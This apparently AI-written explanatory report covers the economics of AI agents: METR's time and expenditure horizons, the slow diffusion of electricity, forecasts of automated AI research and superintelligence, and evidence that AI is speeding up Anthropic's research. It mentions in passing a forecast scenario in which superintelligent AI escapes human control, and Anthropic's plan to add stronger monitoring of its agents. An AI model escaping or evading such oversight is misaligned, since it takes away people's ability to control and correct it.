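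Some work, such as making a program faster, has no defined end. For this work METR uses the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. In the contest to train a small language model quickly, METR (2026) estimated that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest expenditure horizon of the six models, at $3,300.

People would gain about 1.3% for that sum, so the agent had also gained about 1.3% by then. After that it found little more, while people have kept improving the record at a steady cost. Running the agent again may not help, because it may only find the same easy improvements.

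The result depends heavily on what one assumes human work costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR based the $2,500 estimate on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates from the code, at a wage of $150 an hour. It thinks the true cost is probably higher, because the figure leaves out much of the time people spent thinking and the research they drew on. A higher human cost would make the agents look better. But the person who runs the contest would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, because some of the changes worked only under the exact conditions of the test.

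Experiments accounted for roughly 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a cheaper model alone would have saved little. An agent that chose better experiments could save much more, and newer models seem to choose better. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models and 24 human experts to design experiments for eight AI research problems, and had the same coding agent carry out all the designs. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem (interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

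Unlike much research, the problems gave quick feedback and were easy to score. The rate of progress also depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the leading models' efficiency with computing time, relative to the experts, had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts', had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. An economist who put the first figure into a growth model would predict much faster progress than one who used the second.

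If agents eventually beat people at every budget, the two cost curves will never cross and there will be no expenditure horizon. Until then, it may be cheapest to let an agent find the easy improvements and then pay people to continue. The test measured agents working alone, so it doesn't show how much a researcher gains from using one.

### How fast can the gains spread?

A cheap and capable agent raises national productivity only as firms put it to use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that this will take decades. In their view, companies first have to turn better models into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which happens gradually. Safety requirements slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

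Electricity is the classic example of a delay between a new technology and its economic effects. Power stations began to supply American cities in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. The large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in gains from electric power by the way factories worked. A steam engine turned a long shaft that drove every machine by belt, so the machines had to stand near the shaft. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building. The gains from computers were also delayed. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except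 in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

AI agents could spread faster because they need less new equipment. A firm that already has computers can start using an agent the same day. Data centres are expensive, but AI companies and their suppliers build them, and each serves many customers. The software company that He and colleagues studied doubled its code changes per developer in just over a year.

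Electricity's gains were delayed not only by equipment but also by the time factory owners needed to work out a better layout. Similarly, the accounting software firm can subscribe to an agent today and still require two engineers to approve every change. New firms and new projects have fewer old arrangements to replace, which may be one reason the gain at He and colleagues' company came mostly in newer repositories. If so, part of the national gain will come only after new firms grow large enough to affect the total.

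The speed of adoption also determines whether anyone will notice the gain. In the most optimistic scenario based on Acemoglu's rule, AI eventually raises productivity by 8%. Spread evenly over ten years, that is almost 0.8% a year. Over 40 years, roughly the time electricity took, it is 0.2% a year, which normal swings in productivity growth would hide.

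## When do forecasters expect large economic effects, and what could change the pace?

Electricity took about 40 years to change factories, but much of the debate about AI concerns the next two or three years. The simplest forecasts for that period extend METR's trend line.

### Where the trend line leads

GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon is about 40 hours, or one work week. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) uses 167 hours for a working month and 2,000 for a working year. A month's work is about four times as long as Astra's horizon, or 2.1 doublings away, and a year's work is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings away. The wait is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months.

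The table starts from Astra's release in September 2026. The 80% columns start from eight hours, a fifth of Astra's 50% horizon, and are calculated on the assumption that both horizons grow at the same rate.

| Doubling time | A month's work, 50% success | A year's work, 50% success | A month's work, 80% success | A year's work, 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 4 months (January 2027) | 12 months (August 2027) | 9 months (June 2027) | 17 months (January 2028) |
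| 3.6 months | 7 months (April 2027) | 20 months (May 2028) | 16 months (December 2027) | 29 months (January 2029) |
| 4.9 months | 10 months (July 2027) | 28 months (December 2028) | 21 months (June 2028) | 39 months (December 2029) |

The starting value is uncertain because it comes from Faisal's second-hand account of METR's update. If the true horizon is only 20 hours, every date in the middle row is 3.6 months later. The required success rate matters more. At the central pace, AI reaches month-long tasks about eight months later if it must succeed 80% of the time. The delay is almost 13 months if Astra's two horizons are as far apart as those of Claude Opus 4.6.

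METR projects a horizon of 200 hours in July 2027. Growing from 40 hours to 200 in ten months would take 2.3 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. Malo and colleagues find almost the same pace in METR's results since 2023, a doubling every 129 days. The longest horizon in their data is 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026. At their rate, it would reach 40 hours by September 2026 (the month Astra came out), a month's work by June 2027, and a year's work by September 2028.

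These projections agree partly because they all rely on METR's tasks. They also assume that growth continues at its recent pace. If task length went back to doubling every seven months, agents would reach a month's work in November 2027 and a year's work at the end of 2029.

### Why these dates are not economic forecasts

The 167 hours are how long someone new to the project would need. In METR's small comparison, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a newcomer's month of work would take an experienced employee 9 to 33 hours. An agent that reached the milestone in April 2027 would succeed half the time at tasks that take such an employee one to four days, provided the instructions were complete and a computer could check the result.

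Malo and colleagues stress that their projections are not forecasts of when customers will stop buying software and build it themselves. A customer who builds a program also has to check it, connect it to other systems, maintain it and deal with the consequences if it fails.

Suppose a small business pays $500 a month for accounting software, or $18,000 over three years. An agent could write a replacement for $2,000. At $75 an hour for staff time, 40 hours of checking would cost $3,000, and six hours of maintenance a month would cost $16,200 over the three years. The replacement would cost $21,200 in total, so the business keeps its subscription. Even if the agent wrote the program for free, the total would be $19,200. A longer time horizon changes this decision only if agents also take over the checking and maintenance.

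A recent open-source project shows that people can build software quickly with AI without making it ready to replace existing products. In autumn 2026, the makers of the Craft suite set out to copy the functions of 12 commercial programs, including Photoshop and Excel. Within 12 days, they and their AI agents had produced 2.6 million lines of code. The programs' median readiness for real work is 50%, according to the project's own roadmaps.

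Malo and colleagues also looked for a shift in national spending toward software that American firms write for themselves. Its share of software investment fell from 14.0% in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while the share of packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. This is weak evidence against a shift, because the national accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. If the same developers wrote twice as much software with AI for the same pay, that value would not change.

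### What are forecasters predicting?

Some of the best-known forecasts are about AI research rather than the economy. In one, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, the writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's figures on AI's role in its research. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and research might be almost fully automated by the end of that year. OpenAI's target date for a model that can advance AI research is March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

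Other forecasts concern *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In its darker ending, AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027 and people can no longer control it. Luisa Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports more recent views from two AI safety researchers. Buck Shlegeris thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. Ryan Greenblatt says METR's study of Anthropic makes him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely.

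The table sets some of these forecasts beside the economic ones from earlier sections.

| Who | What they forecast | When or how much |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd | Almost full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI (a target) | A model that can advance AI research | March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | By the end of 2027, in the darker ending |
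| Buck Shlegeris | Superintelligence | About one chance in three by late 2027 |
| Executives in four countries | Productivity gain from AI | 1.4% in total from 2026 to 2028 |
| Daron Acemoglu | Productivity gain from AI | 0.66% in total over ten years |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | AI spreading through the economy | Decades |

Some of these forecasts could come true together. If a developer automated the work of 5,000 researchers, that would affect about three in every 100,000 American workers. National productivity would hardly change until other firms adopted the better models that resulted. So Todd's forecast for Anthropic could be right even if productivity rises only 1.4% by 2028.

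The forecasts of superintelligence are harder to reconcile with the economic ones. Acemoglu's calculation covers only savings on existing tasks, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to limit the pace however capable the models become. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 might reply that such a system could start its own firms instead of waiting for old ones to change. Even if everyone agreed on when the technology would arrive, they would still disagree about how quickly it would affect the economy.

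Forecasts of a boom also depend on how people summarise their uncertainty. Suppose an economist gives a 90% chance that the economy will grow by 2% a year in the 2030s and a 10% chance that it will grow by 20%. Her median forecast is 2%, but her average is 3.8%. A survey that reports only medians would hide the chance she gives to a boom.

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have often been too low. In January 2026, a METR employee predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but a month later thought the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*). In an informal poll, METR staff gave an average probability of 29% that the horizon would pass 32 hours in 2026. If the figure for Astra is right, the horizon passed 32 hours in September.

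Forecasts of AI's practical effects have more often been too high than too low. About twice as many McKinsey respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce as later reported that it had. Forecasters also expected AI to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. Naam argues that the *AI 2027* scenario greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can do, although he credits its creators and other forecasters with some remarkably accurate predictions. Adjusting an economic forecast because AI has beaten expectations on benchmarks may therefore move it in the wrong direction.

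### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The trend would speed up if AI helped build better AI. METR's November study of Anthropic, the most detailed outside evidence that this has begun, found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, data on computing and training, and about 15 interviews with staff. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

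If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. According to Rodriguez, the evidence that Anthropic left in the public report includes the timing of the speed-up, which began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code alone for hours at a time. It also includes one researcher's statement that staff were finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. A burst of hiring or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that either could have sustained it for a year.

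ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that Anthropic's deletions from the report make METR's work harder to check. He agrees with many of the conclusions but cautions that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

### How strong is the evidence for a doubling?

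Rodriguez considers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for this jump, Ord finds that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on an index and gained 19 in the past year. If five of those points came from one unusually large training run, the underlying gain was 14 points, or 1.4 times the old pace.

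Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores are just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and almost every version gave a roughly twofold speed-up. But if the jump itself is real, these checks cannot settle Ord's point.

Another explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. Its speed-up looks smaller when METR compares its models with those of other companies. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. However, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that spending and other inputs have grown faster, which suggests a smaller role for AI. METR is confident that training computation did not cause the speed-up, but this does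 not rule out other inputs.

OpenAI's speed-up appears smaller. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the company's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. Anthropic measured its 1.9-fold speed-up against a period that began earlier, in March 2024, so the gap between the two companies may be smaller than it looks. By Naam's rule of thumb, 16.4 points a year corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon every 3.7 months, which is close to METR's estimate for task length.

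### What staff say about their own speed

AI researchers report much larger productivity gains in surveys. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in February 2026, the median answer from Anthropic's researchers was that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. The average answer for Mythos Preview was four times as productive. In October, staff reported a 12-fold gain, double their figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

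Todd doubts the absolute numbers because the developers in METR's first trial greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially.

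OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, which is a more useful question. The median answer was 40% of the team's staff. If output is proportional to team size, a team that produces as much with agents and 60% of its people as it would with everyone and no agents gets about 1.67 times as much from each person (1 / 0.6). If output grows more slowly than team size, because people duplicate each other's work, the implied gain is smaller. People can misjudge this trade too, but they are comparing AI with something they know.

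Kwa estimated the gain from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code. He found that if a line of code is worth as much as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Eight times as much code can yield only about twice as much research. Suppose coding was 40% of a researcher's work and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and her other work is 0.5. As coding got faster, she would move most of her coding time to other work, so she would need to write code about 29 times as fast to produce eight times as much. By the formula for σ, her research output would then be about 2.2 times as high. But if AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, she would have only four times as much useful code, and her research output would be about 1.8 times as high.

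### Will the speed-up feed itself?

Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better models do more of the research, but further progress may become harder as researchers use up the easier ideas.

Suppose AI research now takes 12 months to complete a step of progress that would have taken two years at the old pace, and that each step makes the next 1.5 times as hard. The table shows how long the next steps would take under three assumptions about how much each step also speeds up research.

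| Gain in research speed per step | First step | Second step | Third step | Fourth step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 1.8 times | 12 months | 10 months | 8.3 months | 6.9 months |
| 1.2 times | 12 months | 15 months | 18.8 months | 23.4 months |

Rodriguez warns of the first pattern, in which two years' worth of progress soon takes six weeks. In the third pattern, the pace is almost back to its old level by the fourth step. All three patterns begin with a doubled pace, so METR's result alone is not enough to tell them apart. Tadepalli's simulations do not settle the question either.

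METR saw no serious bottleneck ahead and says it cannot rule out a much faster pace within six months. But staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly as an assistant.

Using many more agents does not seem to bring a proportional gain. For each researcher, OpenAI's agents now work 5.7 eight-hour days every day, up from half a day, but the company's progress on the capability index is only modestly faster than the earlier industry trend. Some of the benefit may come later, since new ideas take time to reach a finished model. Agents' ideas are also often unoriginal. According to The Decoder, in METR's test on the contest to train a small language model, the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle but many were not very original.

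If AI doubled the pace of progress again, the doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to 1.8. The projected date for agents to reach a year's work would then move from May 2028 to July 2027, leaving firms ten months less to prepare.

Falling prices could bring economic effects sooner even if AI can't complete longer tasks. Malo and colleagues report that the cheapest way to solve at least 60% of the tasks on one coding benchmark cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025. At the lower price, a small firm can afford to let an agent try jobs that previously weren't worth the risk of failure.

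### What could slow progress?

Training on longer tasks costs more. Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 training attempts at tasks that take a person one hour. If the cost rises in proportion to task length, the same budget pays for about 60 attempts at tasks that take a month of work. Developers can offset this with cheaper computation or better training methods, but they need to keep finding savings as tasks get longer.

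AI developers also need enough training tasks with results that a computer can check quickly. A program can test a sorting algorithm in seconds, but a company may need a year to find out whether a new product was a good idea. If training on short, checkable tasks teaches models skills that carry over to work with slower results, a shortage of checkable tasks in that work will matter little. If it doesn't, models could keep improving at programming while most other jobs see smaller gains.

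The supply of computing power constrains progress more slowly. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share of existing computing power, developers have to buy more chips, which need data centres and electricity. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and triples that every year. After four years it would spend $810 billion a year, so it could continue only if its revenue also grew enormously or chips became much cheaper.

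Agents now also compete for this computation. OpenAI says that the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in one month. If it kept growing at that rate, it would pass $43,000 a day by April 2027. The company's own costs are probably below its list prices, but growth this fast cannot last long.

Developers could also decide to slow down. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. METR's measurements at Anthropic end in late October, too soon to show whether his appeal changed anything.

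A pause delays the projected dates much less than a lasting slowdown does. If every leading developer stopped training for three months, the projected date for AI to do a year's work would move from May to August 2028. If they instead halved the growth rate permanently, the date would move to early 2030. A pause by one company might not delay the date at all, because a rival could set the next record.

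The effect of a slowdown also depends on how a company slows down. Holding back a finished model delays economic effects because customers can't use it, but the developer can still use it for research. Anthropic's three unreleased models show how large the gap between what a developer and its customers can use may become. METR's public trend line would miss this progress until the company released a model, and the horizon might then appear to jump.

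Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, its public risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private data. The uncertainty range was 1.3 to 3, so it was unclear whether the company had reached the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market launch, that it has crossed the threshold and is evaluating what follows. The safeguards could slow its research if, for example, staff had to approve more of what the AI agents do.
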